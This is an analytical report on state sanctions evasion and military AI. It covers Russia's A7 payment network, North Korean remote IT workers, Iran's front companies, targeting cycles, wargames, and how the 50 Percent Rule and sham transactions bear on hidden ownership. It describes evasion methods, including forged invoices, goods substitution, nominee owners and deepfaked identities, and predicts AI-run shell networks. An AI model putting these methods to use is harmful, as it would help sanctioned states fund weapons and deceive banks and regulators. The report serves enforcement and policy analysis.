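# How States Use AI for Sanctions Evasion, Battlefield Targeting and War Planning

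## What are sanctions, shell companies and targeting, and where does AI come in?

Sanctions are legal bans by a state or an international body on trade, payments or other dealings with named people, firms or countries. A government that wants to keep trading under sanctions has to hide its role, usually behind shell companies that seem to belong to someone else. Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack and how. Different ministries handle sanctions and targeting, but both are intelligence work, in which people collect scattered records, work out who or what they refer to, and try to act before the other side can make the information out of date. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of that work in both fields.

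### What sanctions forbid and how banks screen for them

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers American economic sanctions. Its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes several kinds. Some programmes name particular people and firms. Americans may not deal with them and must freeze any of their property that comes into American hands. Other programmes cover a government, a sector of a country's economy or, for Cuba and North Korea, the whole country. Secondary sanctions apply to foreigners who do certain business with a listed party, so a bank in a third country can lose its accounts at American banks. The main list is public and contains thousands of names of people, companies, ships and aircraft.

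Other governments keep their own lists. According to OFAC's comparison of the two systems, British sanctions rest on British statutes, including a 2018 act, and on laws that implement UN Security Council resolutions. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, deals mainly with North Korea and Iran, which both came under UN sanctions over their nuclear and missile programmes. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since October 2006, when it first tested a nuclear weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted those on Iran, and in August 2025 France, Germany and the UK began the procedure to restore them.

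Banks do much of the daily enforcement through screening. Software compares customers, the parties to payments and trade documents with the sanctions lists and flags possible matches. An employee then checks whether each match is real, since different people can share a name. If a listed party has an interest in the money, the bank blocks it by moving it into a separate interest-bearing account, where the owner keeps title to it but cannot move it. If the transaction breaks a ban but no listed party has an interest in it, as can happen with payments connected to North Korea, the bank rejects it. If the alert was false, or OFAC has issued a licence, the payment can go through. Banks must report every block and rejection to OFAC within ten business days.

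Arnold explains that traditional screening applies fixed rules, checking whether a payment crosses a reporting threshold and whether a name matches one on a list. A company that is on no list and whose payments look ordinary triggers neither rule.

### Shell companies and beneficial owners

A sanctioned state still has to sell its exports, buy parts and machines, and pay people abroad. A careful bank would block these transactions if they were in the state's own name, so the state needs companies that look unconnected to it. A shell company, which is registered but does little or no real business, can hold an account or pass a payment along. A front company poses as the buyer or payer in place of the real one. Iranian purchasing agents, for instance, would send dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers while posing as customers in countries free of export restrictions, and the goods often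 travelled through third countries under false descriptions. Arnold, who sat on the UN panel of experts on North Korea from 2019 to 2021, says the panel documented hundreds of cases of successful evasion between 2009 and 2024.

Every such company has a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names are on its papers. Suppose a sanctioned arms dealer owns all of a holding company in one country. The holding company owns 60 per cent of a second firm elsewhere, and that firm owns all of a small trading company, which opens a bank account. The trading company is not on any sanctions list, but it is still blocked under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule because a blocked person owns at least half of it through the chain. The rule would also apply if two sanctioned partners held 30 and 20 per cent, because their shares are added together. But the bank can apply the rule only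 if it can see the chain. If the dealer puts the holding company's shares in the name of a cousin or a hired stand-in, the registers show an unlisted owner at every level, even though the dealer is still the beneficial owner.

Investigators often discover sanctions evasion networks through the evaders' mistakes. Each shell company needs forms, filings and a plausible address, and the people who run a network can manage only so many of these without errors. In one case that Arnold describes, UN investigators noticed errors in the registration of a ship, the *Koti*, which led them to evasion networks they had not known about. Software that could do this paperwork accurately and in bulk would ease the evaders' shortage of people, and this is the main way AI is relevant to sanctions evasion.

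### The targeting cycle

On the battlefield, the hidden thing is more likely to be a launcher or a headquarters. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a manual for all the American services, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force considers for possible engagement or other action. Most targets should come out of planning. The commander sets objectives, and the staff looks for things whose loss would help achieve them, matches weapons to each and estimates the harm to civilians. The commander then approves a list. *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) calls this deliberate targeting and gives it a time frame of days or weeks. Dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late for the list, has a time frame of hours.

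During the fighting itself the targeting cycle has six steps. A mobile missile launcher makes a convenient example.

1. Find: a drone or another sensor picks up a vehicle that may be a launcher, and analysts decide whether it deserves a closer look.
2. Fix: they point more sensors at it, confirm what it is, pin down its exact position and estimate how long it will stay there.
3. Track: they keep it in view. If they lose it, they go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
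4. Target: the staff checks that the launcher fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no restriction protects it. They estimate the damage to civilians nearby, compare the available weapons and recommend one, and someone with the authority approves the strike.
5. Engage: the order goes to the chosen unit, which must receive and understand it, and the unit strikes.
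6. Assess: analysts look at the result and may recommend a second strike.

(American manuals use "joint targeting cycle" for the longer process that starts with the commander's objectives, and place these steps inside its fifth phase.) The steps can overlap, and a single aircraft with a camera and a missile may carry out nearly all of them. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing tie up sensors, while the target and engage steps take staff time and decisions. An army that wants to move faster can therefore try to automate the watching, the deciding or both. In the 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the decision to authorise a strike that may kill or injure civilians must not rest solely on a mechanical or numerical process.

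### Courses of action, simulations and wargames

Individual strikes serve a larger plan, which begins as one of several courses of action. Each course of action is a complete option for carrying out the mission, such as crossing a river by the northern bridge. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the staff develops several, tests and compares them, and recommends one to the commander, who may accept it, change it, merge it with another or ask for a new one.

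Planners can test an option with a battle simulation, a computer model of how the forces would fight from a given starting position. Simulating the northern crossing a thousand times, varying the chance events each time, gives a range of possible losses and arrival times. Those figures can be no better than the rules and data in the model.

In a wargame, players make decisions for the opposing sides, so one player may blow up a bridge before the other side's troops reach it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes wargames from simulations by the players' decisions, which drive the game even when a simulation calculates the results. In 1905 a British general, J. M. Grierson, ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34 days, too late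 to save France, and the government reworked its plans.

Players choose differently each time, so nobody can repeat a wargame exactly. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. NATO planners are likewise meant to treat the results as signs of risk and opportunity. Ideally, they play each of their own options against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, which takes a lot of time and staff. AI might draft the options, speed up the simulation or replace a player, but success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it would succeed at the others.

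### Four kinds of AI

Computer vision software labels what appears in images or video, for example by marking one part of a picture as probably a truck and another as probably a launcher. Armies want it because they have more cameras than people to watch the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS to the US military's main AI-supported targeting platform, cites a 2022 estimate from the satellite company Maxar. Its technology chief estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

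Network analysis finds connections in linked records, such as company registers, shareholdings, directors' addresses and payments. It can pick out a group of firms that seem to share one owner, or a chain of payments that resembles money laundering. In a Bank for International Settlements experiment that Arnold cites, machine-learning models that used network patterns caught criminal behaviour that fixed rules had missed. An evader could use the same tools to check how easily the hidden owner could be found. Armies also map people this way, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff include social network analysis among the methods for use against hostile networks.

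A large language model takes in text, and often images or computer code, and produces text such as a summary, a translation, a draft order or an invoice for nonexistent goods. It is trained on very large amounts of writing, so one model can do many jobs without special training for each. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Maven programme at a US intelligence agency, has said that language models can also identify patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

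An AI agent is usually a language model with a goal and access to other software, such as a search engine, a company registry or a bank's payment system. Given an instruction, it carries out a series of actions, such as searches, filings and transfers, with limited human direction between them. Many banks and business-service firms now offer interfaces through which a program can make payments or register a company. Arnold regards the spread of these interfaces as a key driver of the use of agents in finance, by honest and dishonest users alike.

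### AI-assisted and AI-enabled evasion

In AI-assisted evasion, as Arnold defines it, people run the scheme and use a model for separate tasks, such as forging a bank statement or filling in a company registration. In AI-enabled evasion, AI runs the entire scheme autonomously. Someone might tell a system to move a sum from a sanctioned company to an offshore account with as little risk of detection as possible, and leave it to choose the shell companies, route and timing.

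The difference matters to investigators because they break up a human network by arresting the people who hold it together, whereas software agents could carry on without their supervisors or start again from copies. Arnold expects evaders to move from assisted to enabled methods over the next three to five years, but accepts that AI has so far mostly made existing methods faster and larger. The paper uses the terms slightly inconsistently, applying "AI-enabled" to North Korean IT workers who used AI to write job applications and disguise their faces in video interviews. People ran those schemes, so by the stricter definition they were AI-assisted.

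### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about secret state activity comes in four grades. Documented evidence consists of leaked files, such as those from the Russian payment network A7, official findings and court records. It can be partial, and a government may publish findings for its own reasons, but others can examine the record. Less of this evidence has been available on North Korea since Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts in March 2024.

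Reported evidence comes from the press and rests on unnamed sources. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell what was measured or what it was compared with.

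Other claims rest on a trial or experiment. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven software matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. This finding is far more definite than an anonymous estimate, but exercises leave out much of what goes wrong in war.

Predicted uses are those that experts think possible or likely but of which they have no example. Many of the uses Arnold describes are of this kind. Arnold drew on interviews with AI experts, official reports and a literature review, and states that the predictions assume AI use will keep growing. Arnold's key findings include the claim that AI can automate the administration of large shell company networks, but in the chapter on the subject Arnold writes that generative AI "has the potential" to do so, and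 cites no network that worked this way. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, judged in June 2025 that the evidence on AI in this field was "too nascent to draw conclusions".

The evidence on sanctions evasion consists mostly of documented cases in which AI helped with single tasks and forecasts of schemes that AI would run, with little in between. The evidence on targeting and war planning comes mostly from press reports and military tests, because armies are more willing to publicise exercises than to release records of strikes.

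## Which states have used AI to evade sanctions?

North Korea's use of AI to evade sanctions is the best documented. An American employer, Microsoft and the companies that run the language models have each described specific tasks that AI did for North Koreans working abroad under false names. Russia runs a larger scheme, the A7 payment network, but the only evidence that A7 uses AI is one Latvian official's statement in late November 2026 and a few words in an American alert. American officials have described Iran's front companies and cryptocurrency dealings in detail without attributing them to AI.

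### Russia's A7 payment network

Russian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment orders, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Russian importers needed another way to pay foreign suppliers. In late 2024, Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that serves the arms industry, set up A7 with Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch convicted of fraud. According to *A7 Abroad*, a study by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, Shor owns most of A7, while Promsvyazbank and VEB.RF, a state development corporation, own the rest and provide much of the finance.

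The British National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026), an August alert to banks, describes how a payment works. A Russian company that wants to pay a supplier in China buys a promissory note from A7, a written promise to pay that serves as credit. A7 already holds money outside Russia in the bank accounts of shell companies, which it calls sub-agents. One of these pays the supplier from its own account, using a false invoice for an ordinary-looking sale. No bank transfer leaves Russia for that purchase, so the supplier's bank sees one foreign trading company paying another. People in Russia operate the sub-agents' accounts. They write to banks from websites and email addresses that A7 made for the shell companies, and they disguise their location when they log in.

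The agency warns that its analysts evaluate flash alerts less fully than its other alerts, but A7's own files support this alert's central claim. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on hundreds of thousands of the company's internal documents, in an investigation that The Irish Times republished. A7 had moved more than $6.9 billion through the international banking system. The real total is probably higher, because the reporters could not put a value on a further 17,500 payments. They found 100 front companies that had made payments, and the documents mention at least 100 more. Most were in Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The largest single payer was a Kyrgyz state trading company, which has since closed. Accounts at Standard Chartered in Hong Kong received $1.1 billion from A7-linked companies between late 2024 and August 2025.

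Much of the work behind these payments was clerical. A7 kept a library of thousands of corporate stamps. Some were fakes, and staff had copied others from companies' genuine papers without the companies' knowledge. Employees had instructions for describing sanctioned goods in ways that would not alarm banks, and they prepared the forged documents in advance.

In an internal chat from February 2025, for example, A7's staff discussed a bank's question about a Russian client's payment for 500 night-vision scopes, which cost 3.6 million renminbi (about €447,000). They had already forged papers saying that the client was buying toughened glass. They considered changing this to footwear, but kept glass after one of them pointed out that earlier payments to the same recipient had been for cameras and optical goods, so shoes might look odd.

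The forgers had trouble keeping their documents consistent, and they dealt with it by talking to each other. The leaked files also describe some software, including tools to keep stray Cyrillic letters out of documents that were supposed to come from companies with no Russian connection. That is a simple text-processing job, and nothing in the Financial Times account suggests that A7 used advanced AI for it. The tools don't seem to have worked every time. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, issued its own alert on A7 in October 2026. Misplaced Cyrillic characters in English documents are still among the warning signs, according to a summary in The National Law Review, a legal news site.

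Banks caught some of this activity. On 20 January 2025 A7's companies sent a burst of payments through a Kyrgyz bank to accounts at Standard Chartered, and one recipient got exactly 20 million renminbi in 12 payments. Standard Chartered held payments from that bank in February, and the recipients' accounts closed soon afterwards. A7 then sent more of its business through the UAE, where front companies had opened accounts at First Abu Dhabi, the country's largest bank. Emirati banks asked questions too, and A7 answered with more false invoices. First Abu Dhabi told the Financial Times that it had already identified and closed all the accounts in question.

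Estimates of A7's size differ by more than a factor of ten. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web* (2026), a copy of the US Treasury's announcement of 1 October, includes two of them. A7 claimed in January 2026 to have handled 7.5 trillion roubles, or $91.5 billion, which would be about 13 per cent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN's investigators traced more than $17 billion through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026. The Financial Times total is lower at least partly because its bank figures stop in August 2025. It is less clear why A7's figure is so much higher than FinCEN's. A7 uses its size to sell its service, so it has good reason to exaggerate. It may also be counting deals that never went through a sub-agent's bank account, and investigators may have missed some that did. The $17 billion is the better figure for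 what went through the sub-agents, but it is probably a minimum.

FinCEN also found that by June 2026 A7 had hundreds of sub-agents, with accounts at about 435 financial institutions in at least 83 countries. Russia uses A7, and Treasury says that Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard do too. Treasury also says that A7 has facilitated transactions related to North Korean thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges.

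The British government sanctioned A7 in May 2025. On 1 October 2026 OFAC designated the whole network a transnational criminal organisation. FinCEN also proposed a rule barring American financial institutions from handling transfers that involve the sub-agents. The designation took effect immediately, but according to The Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026), the transfer ban was still a proposal in mid-October.

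### Does A7 forge documents with AI?

A7's operators use AI to forge documents that they submit to traditional lenders, according to Paulis Iļjenkovs, then deputy head of Latvia's Financial Intelligence Service, which coordinates sanctions enforcement there. UA.News' *Latvian financial intelligence calls Russia's crypto trading a sign sanctions work*, a Ukrainian news item that credits the cryptocurrency outlet CoinDesk, reports his claim in one sentence.

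A Czech article on Centrum.cz makes a stronger claim. It says that A7 launched a platform called A7 International in mid-October 2026, that the platform began using AI on a massive scale to generate false invoices and business documents, and that Iļjenkovs drew attention to this in late November. The two reports differ on the scale of the AI use and on whether it is specific to the new platform. Both paraphrase Iļjenkovs, and neither describes a forged document, names an AI model or explains how Latvian investigators could tell that AI had produced the documents.

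Iļjenkovs was in a good position to know. According to UA.News' *Head of Latvia's Financial Intelligence Service Toms Platacis to leave service*, Iļjenkovs had worked at the agency for more than seven years, was deputy for sanctions, and planned to leave at the end of November. The agency received 419 sanctions-related reports in the third quarter of 2026, so its staff may well have seen A7's paperwork. A statement from a named official about their own field is better evidence than an anonymous one, but the two articles that repeat this statement both rely on the same person.

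FinCEN's October alert offers some support. It lists falsified or AI-altered invoices, and documents created or modified with AI, as warning signs for banks. But these are only things to look for, and The National Law Review's summary of the alert gives no example of an A7 invoice altered with AI. The alert also came out almost two months before Iļjenkovs spoke, so the Latvian claim may partly rest on it.

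The Czech article describes another tool, internal A7 software that, according to unnamed analysts, automatically replaces sensitive goods on an invoice with everyday ones, such as LED lights or storage racks, and keeps the total unchanged. If they are right, A7 has automated part of what the clerks did by hand in the night-vision case. The software need not use AI, since a fixed list of substitutes would be enough. Swapping goods this way would also help explain another of FinCEN's warning signs, goods with implausible prices, because a total that was right for military optics will rarely be right for the same number of lamps.

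A7's forgery is documented, but its use of AI is only reported, because nobody has published a document or technical analysis that shows it. The leak cannot settle the matter, since its bank records end more than a year before the alleged change. The claim is plausible, as a company with thousands of forgeries to produce might well have tried a language model by late 2026. Even on the stronger version of the claim, A7's staff run the network and AI writes some of the papers, which Arnold would class as AI-assisted evasion.

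### North Korea's remote IT workers

In North Korea's scheme, programmers, many of them living in China or Russia, use stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and the state takes most of their pay. In December 2017 the UN Security Council ordered member states to send North Korean workers home within two years, so their employment abroad itself breaches sanctions.

The scheme depends on helpers in other countries. An accomplice in the United States, for instance, receives the employer's laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker appears to be logging in from there. In July 2025 an American court sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. According to the US Justice Department, Chapman's operation used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million.

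North Korea's IT worker scheme did not need AI to get started. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned employers that a single North Korean IT worker could earn more than $300,000 a year and a team more than $3 million. The UN panel of experts reported in March 2024 that the workers brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year. Because that range is so wide and the scheme was already well established, the revenue figures cannot show how much AI has added. Evidence of AI's contribution has to come from the tasks the workers use it for.

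In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security company, reported that it had hired a software engineer who applied under a stolen American identity. The application photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and the person who appeared in four video interviews matched it. KnowBe4 noticed the fraud because the laptop it sent the engineer began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

Microsoft found evidence of the same scheme in October 2024, when its threat intelligence team discovered an online repository of the workers' materials, including CVs, records of work and payments, and photographs from before and after AI had improved them. In a June 2025 report on a group it calls Jasper Sleet, Microsoft said that workers had used a face-swapping tool to put their own pictures into stolen identity documents, and that some had tried voice-changing software. The company suspended 3,000 Outlook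 and Hotmail accounts that it attributed to the workers.

It is less clear whether the workers change their faces during live interviews. Arnold's RUSI paper describes some who did. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it had not seen them combine AI video and voice, though it thought the combination could deceive interviewers. In April 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a test in which a researcher with no experience of image manipulation made a live false face for video interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. The test shows that the technique is within the workers' reach, but not how often they use it.

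In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose behaviour fitted the North Korean remote-worker scheme. The users had generated CVs, cover letters and online profiles for fictitious applicants, and had invented people to act as references. Once they had a job, they used the models to write code and message colleagues. They also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours and logging in from unauthorised countries.

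Anthropic described similar use in its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. North Korean operatives had used its model, Claude, to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the daily work at large American technology companies. Anthropic concluded that, because of AI, North Korea no longer needed to spend years training people for these jobs. People who could not write basic code or professional English without help were getting hired and staying employed.

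That claim is the most important one about AI in this scheme, because it would mean that North Korea could send out many more workers than it has trained. Anthropic can see what these users asked Claude to do, and someone who needs help with every email probably could not do the job alone. But it has little information about workers who use other models or none, so it cannot show how far the workforce has grown. Attribution is also uncertain. In a follow-up report in June 2025, OpenAI said that the behaviour matched what others had publicly attributed to North Korea, but that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities.

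The finding that the workers use AI is still well supported. An employer, Microsoft and two AI companies reached it from different records, and each described specific tasks the workers used AI for.

American banks face the same kind of forgery when customers open accounts, although most of it probably has nothing to do with sanctions. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on identifying deepfakes targeting financial institutions* (2024), FinCEN had seen an increase over two years in reports of suspected deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that pass as real). The alert concerned fraud in general. Banks often found the false documents by rechecking a customer's account-opening papers or investigating an account that already showed unusual activity. Photographs that had passed the first check came under suspicion because they did not fit the rest of the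 customer's profile, or because many similar accounts showed coordinated activity.

### Iran

A FinCEN (2026) alert describes how Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers directly to the Supreme Leader, evades sanctions. The Guard smuggles oil to foreign buyers, mostly small independent refineries in China, and uses the proceeds for weapons and for armed groups abroad. Ageing tankers carry the oil under the names of foreign shipping companies, sometimes with forged papers that label it as a Malaysian blend.

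The money returns through what FinCEN calls shadow banking. Iranian banks have set up companies to manage their clients' foreign business. These companies work through exchange houses, which create front companies in third countries. The front companies open ordinary bank accounts there, so an Iranian buyer can pay a foreign seller without the money entering Iran.

FinCEN estimates that likely shell companies with signs of Iranian activity moved $5 billion in 2024, mainly to the UAE from accounts at Chinese banks held by companies based in Hong Kong. The companies are only "likely" shells because analysts identified them by features such as recent registration, little or no online presence, large payments with no clear purpose, or an address shared with a sanctioned firm. Some may turn out to be innocent, and Iranian companies without these features will have escaped notice.

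Iran also uses cryptocurrency to evade sanctions. In September 2025, OFAC sanctioned two Iranian financial facilitators, Alireza Derakhshan and Arash Estaki Alivand. Between 2023 and 2025, they had arranged the purchase of more than $100 million in digital assets for oil sales that benefited the Iranian government, and had moved the assets through front companies in several countries. In January 2026, OFAC sanctioned two UK-registered digital asset exchanges linked to an Iranian businessman and sanctions evader. The exchanges' crypto addresses had processed funds for the Guard. Iran relies especially on stablecoins, tokens tied in value to a currency such as the dollar, because they are easy to trade and their price stays steady.

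The forgeries go beyond invoices. In September 2026 FinCEN issued another alert, on how Iranian airlines obtain aircraft and parts. According to The National Law Review's summary, *FinCEN's Iranian Aviation Alert* (2026), front companies posing as technology, aviation or logistics firms buy the parts, and purchases may come with fabricated insurance records, registration data and American export or sanctions licences.

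A language model could help write such papers, which may be why people assume that Iran uses one. FinCEN's alert on the Guard does not mention AI, but the omission proves little, because FinCEN worked from banks' reports, press and industry sources, and law enforcement information. A bank may notice that an invoice is false without being able to tell whether a clerk or a model wrote it.

In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian state hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed groups it tracked. Google described them using it for hacking and propaganda, such as researching defence organisations and producing material for influence campaigns, but not for running front companies.

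The closest link between Iran's sanctions evasion and AI is through A7. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports Treasury's finding that one sub-agent received nearly $140 million while working with participants in Iran's shadow fleet, the tankers that carry its oil outside normal maritime rules. If the Latvian claim that A7 now forges documents with AI is right, and applies to Iranian customers as well as Russian ones, banks may already be processing some Iranian trade using AI-written documents, even if no one in Iran has used a model.

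### What armies get from evasion

Night-vision scopes were a small part of what A7 paid for. In the leaked files, the Financial Times found payments for military equipment and for purchases by Russia's security services, and the National Crime Agency cites research identifying major Russian arms producers as A7 clients. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine targets Russian crypto, virtual assets in updated sanctions*, Ukraine's chief sanctions officer, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, describes payments in A7's rouble-backed stablecoin for electronic components and other goods with both civilian and military uses. He puts such transactions at more than $5 billion a month. In February 2026 the Ukrainian government said A7 had enabled payments for parts used in Russian missiles.

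Ukraine is at war with Russia and wants tougher sanctions, so these figures need some caution, but the parts themselves are physical evidence. Iļjenkovs told Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency, on 30 November 2026 that Ukrainian services still find Western-made components in Russian drones and ballistic missiles. Iļjenkovs also said that at least 85 per cent of Russia's recent supply of dual-use and other critical goods comes from countries outside the G7 group of rich democracies, including China and Hong Kong. Russia pays well over the normal price for these goods. On this account, sanctions have made the Russian army's imports more expensive and slower to arrange, but it still gets them through evasion.

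Iran's purchases through A7 look smaller. Treasury found that one sub-agent had sent about $1.6 million to a company linked to buying weapons for Iran. A small sum can still matter a lot when it pays for a part the buyer cannot make, and the $140 million connected to the shadow fleet helps sustain the oil income that the Guard uses to buy weapons.

Russia's military AI depends on the same kind of trade. A Kontur study of October 2026 covered 106 Russian bodies that work on military AI and their dependence on imported chips. Russian developers can download open models for free, but somebody has to buy the processors abroad, pay for them and describe them on an invoice. A7 sells the payment and the invoice description as a service. The one purchase that the Financial Times traced in detail was of scopes, not processors, so the link between A7's money and Russia's military AI is still an inference.

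## Can AI hide company ownership better than AI can uncover it?

Published evidence does not settle whether AI is better at hiding company ownership or uncovering it. Criminals have used AI to get false identities past banks' checks, but AI-run networks of shell companies are still a prediction. AI has helped banks find more suspicious accounts in simulations, but these used artificial payments rather than ownership records. The baseline for comparison is A7, whose staff ran hundreds of front companies using stored stamps, forged invoices and extensive discussion.

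### One map for both sides

Investigators can treat ownership as a network in which each person or company is a point and each stake is a line from the owner to the company, marked with a percentage. Other lines can show shared directors, addresses, family ties and payments. Hiding ownership means breaking the visible path between a sanctioned person and a company, which investigators then have to find again.

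The records that show who owns a company are scattered. One country's register names a shareholder, another names that shareholder's directors, and a bank knows who pays the company. Software helps to join these records, for instance by matching different spellings of one director's name. Investigators made such connections in a case from the Financial Action Task Force's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), in which several shell companies hid the owner of luxury cars worth several hundred thousand euros. The last company in the chain was a German firm whose official business was managing the cars. German investigators proved that it existed only to conceal the owner, who was on the EU's Russia sanctions list, and then traced more assets to the same person.

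An evader can draw the same map to see which links an outsider could find. This is easier than the investigator's task, because the evader already knows who the real owner is, while to the investigator a well-hidden stake looks the same as no stake at all. But the investigator may need only one good link, which can lead to everything else the owner holds, as it did in the German case.

### Who is blocked when ownership is split

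*The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that a company that falls under the 50 Percent Rule itself counts as a blocked person. This matters when ownership runs through several companies.

Suppose a blocked person owns 50 per cent of company A and 50 per cent of company B. A and B each own 25 per cent of company C, and none of C's other owners is blocked. Multiplying the stakes along each path gives the person an economic share of 25 per cent of C, 12.5 per cent through each company. C is still blocked, because A and B are themselves blocked as half-owned companies, and their full stakes in C add up to 50 per cent.

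Small changes can reverse the result:

| Stakes | Person's multiplied share of the last company | Blocked by the 50 Percent Rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of A and 50% of B, which each own 25% of C | 25% | Yes |
| 50% of A and 49% of B, which each own 25% of C | 24.75% | No, because only A's 25% counts |
| 49% of D, which owns all of E | 49% | No, because D is not blocked |

An ordinary program can do this calculation. It starts with the listed names, marks every company in which marked parties hold at least half, and repeats until it finds no more. This works even when companies own shares in each other. AI is useful earlier, for finding the stakes, matching the names and noticing that a declared owner is probably a stand-in.

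The table also shows why an evader might try to sell down to 49 per cent. OFAC addressed such paper sales in its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026). If a blocked person gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in practice, OFAC still treats the property as blocked. In one of its examples, an oligarch transferred a private jet to a trust whose only beneficiary was his wife, but kept travelling on the jet. The warning signs include sales to relatives, prices that make no commercial sense, transfers close to the date of a sanctions listing, and a blocked person's continued involvement.

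OFAC had already acted on this view. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, almost $216 million for managing an investment for the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. But GVA's managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and knew that his nephew was acting for him.

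The guidance is explanatory and does not have the force of law. Another firm, Davis Polk, complains that OFAC has left companies to work out what keeps this exception from nullifying the 50 Percent Rule. Even if software on either side maps shareholdings perfectly, the map no longer settles a case. An evader can't rely on a structure that stays just below the threshold, and OFAC treats unnecessary complexity as a warning sign. Percentages aren't enough for a bank either. The GVA case was decided by the dealings of GVA's managers with a family, which no company register records.

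### The prediction of AI-run shell networks

Arnold predicts that generative AI could take over most of the work of creating and running shell companies. It could produce registration details that appear unrelated, maintain simple websites, handle routine administration and make small transactions so that the companies seem active. Some companies might lie dormant until a new sanctions listing made them useful. AI could also design chains of ownership across several countries, with trusts, hired stand-ins and invented people as shareholders, to make the real owner as hard to find as possible.

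If this worked, it would remove much of what investigators rely on now. They look for mistakes in paperwork, as with the ship *Koti*, and for addresses, directors or service providers shared by supposedly separate companies. They also recognise the usual ways of building these structures. Software that kept every filing consistent and varied the details would leave fewer such clues.

The clerical part of the prediction is believable. Current language models can fill in forms and keep a set of documents consistent, which took A7's forgers a lot of effort. The claim about optimal ownership structures is weaker, because optimising a structure requires information about what banks and investigators can see and how they react to it, and much of that is confidential.

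Arnold also accepts that evaders will still need intermediaries, secretive jurisdictions and opaque financial structures. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that AI-enabled evasion is a "fundamental change", which has less support.

The US State Department funded Arnold's research, which ran from June to November 2025. The department has an interest in tougher enforcement against North Korea and Iran, which is a reason to examine the paper's predictions closely, though its documented cases come largely from public records that others can check. FATF, which drew on cases from many governments, was more cautious in June 2025. It said that countries had identified AI as a challenge for sanctions enforcement but that there were few case studies. Its examples of hidden ownership, from Germany, Senegal and the European Commission, do not mention AI.

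### What a shell company still needs from others

A shell company is useful only if a registry records it, a bank opens an account and keeps it open, and a supplier sends goods. AI can prepare the application, but someone else decides whether to approve it. Good paperwork may be enough for a registry that checks little. Banks usually check more, and the best evidence that AI helps evaders concerns banks' identity checks.

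FATF's December 2025 study *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes how criminals in one jurisdiction combined details from stolen identity documents with their own to make new identities, opened bank accounts with them and got past facial recognition. In another country, fraudsters made a false television report about a company's share offering and moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency. They used deepfakes to pass the identity checks on their cryptocurrency wallets, and the false digital identities made it harder to identify the beneficial owner. The authorities still traced the money. These were fraud cases, not state sanctions evasion, but a sanctions evader would have to get through the same kind of check.

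The study therefore adds real evidence about deepfakes to FATF's June judgment, but its evidence on AI agents and shell companies is much thinner. FATF describes fully automated laundering as a potential risk and sets out scenarios, including an AI adviser that finds weak jurisdictions for sanctions evaders. It says several of the scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify which.

Banks keep monitoring companies that pass the first check. In FATF's Senegalese case, a North Korean-owned company that supplied construction machinery cashed an unusual number of cheques, for more than €300,000. The bank investigated and found that the parent company was in Pyongyang and on a UN sanctions list. Better paperwork would not have prevented the alert, because the company's behaviour caused it. But AI-invented owners might have stopped the bank from finding the parent.

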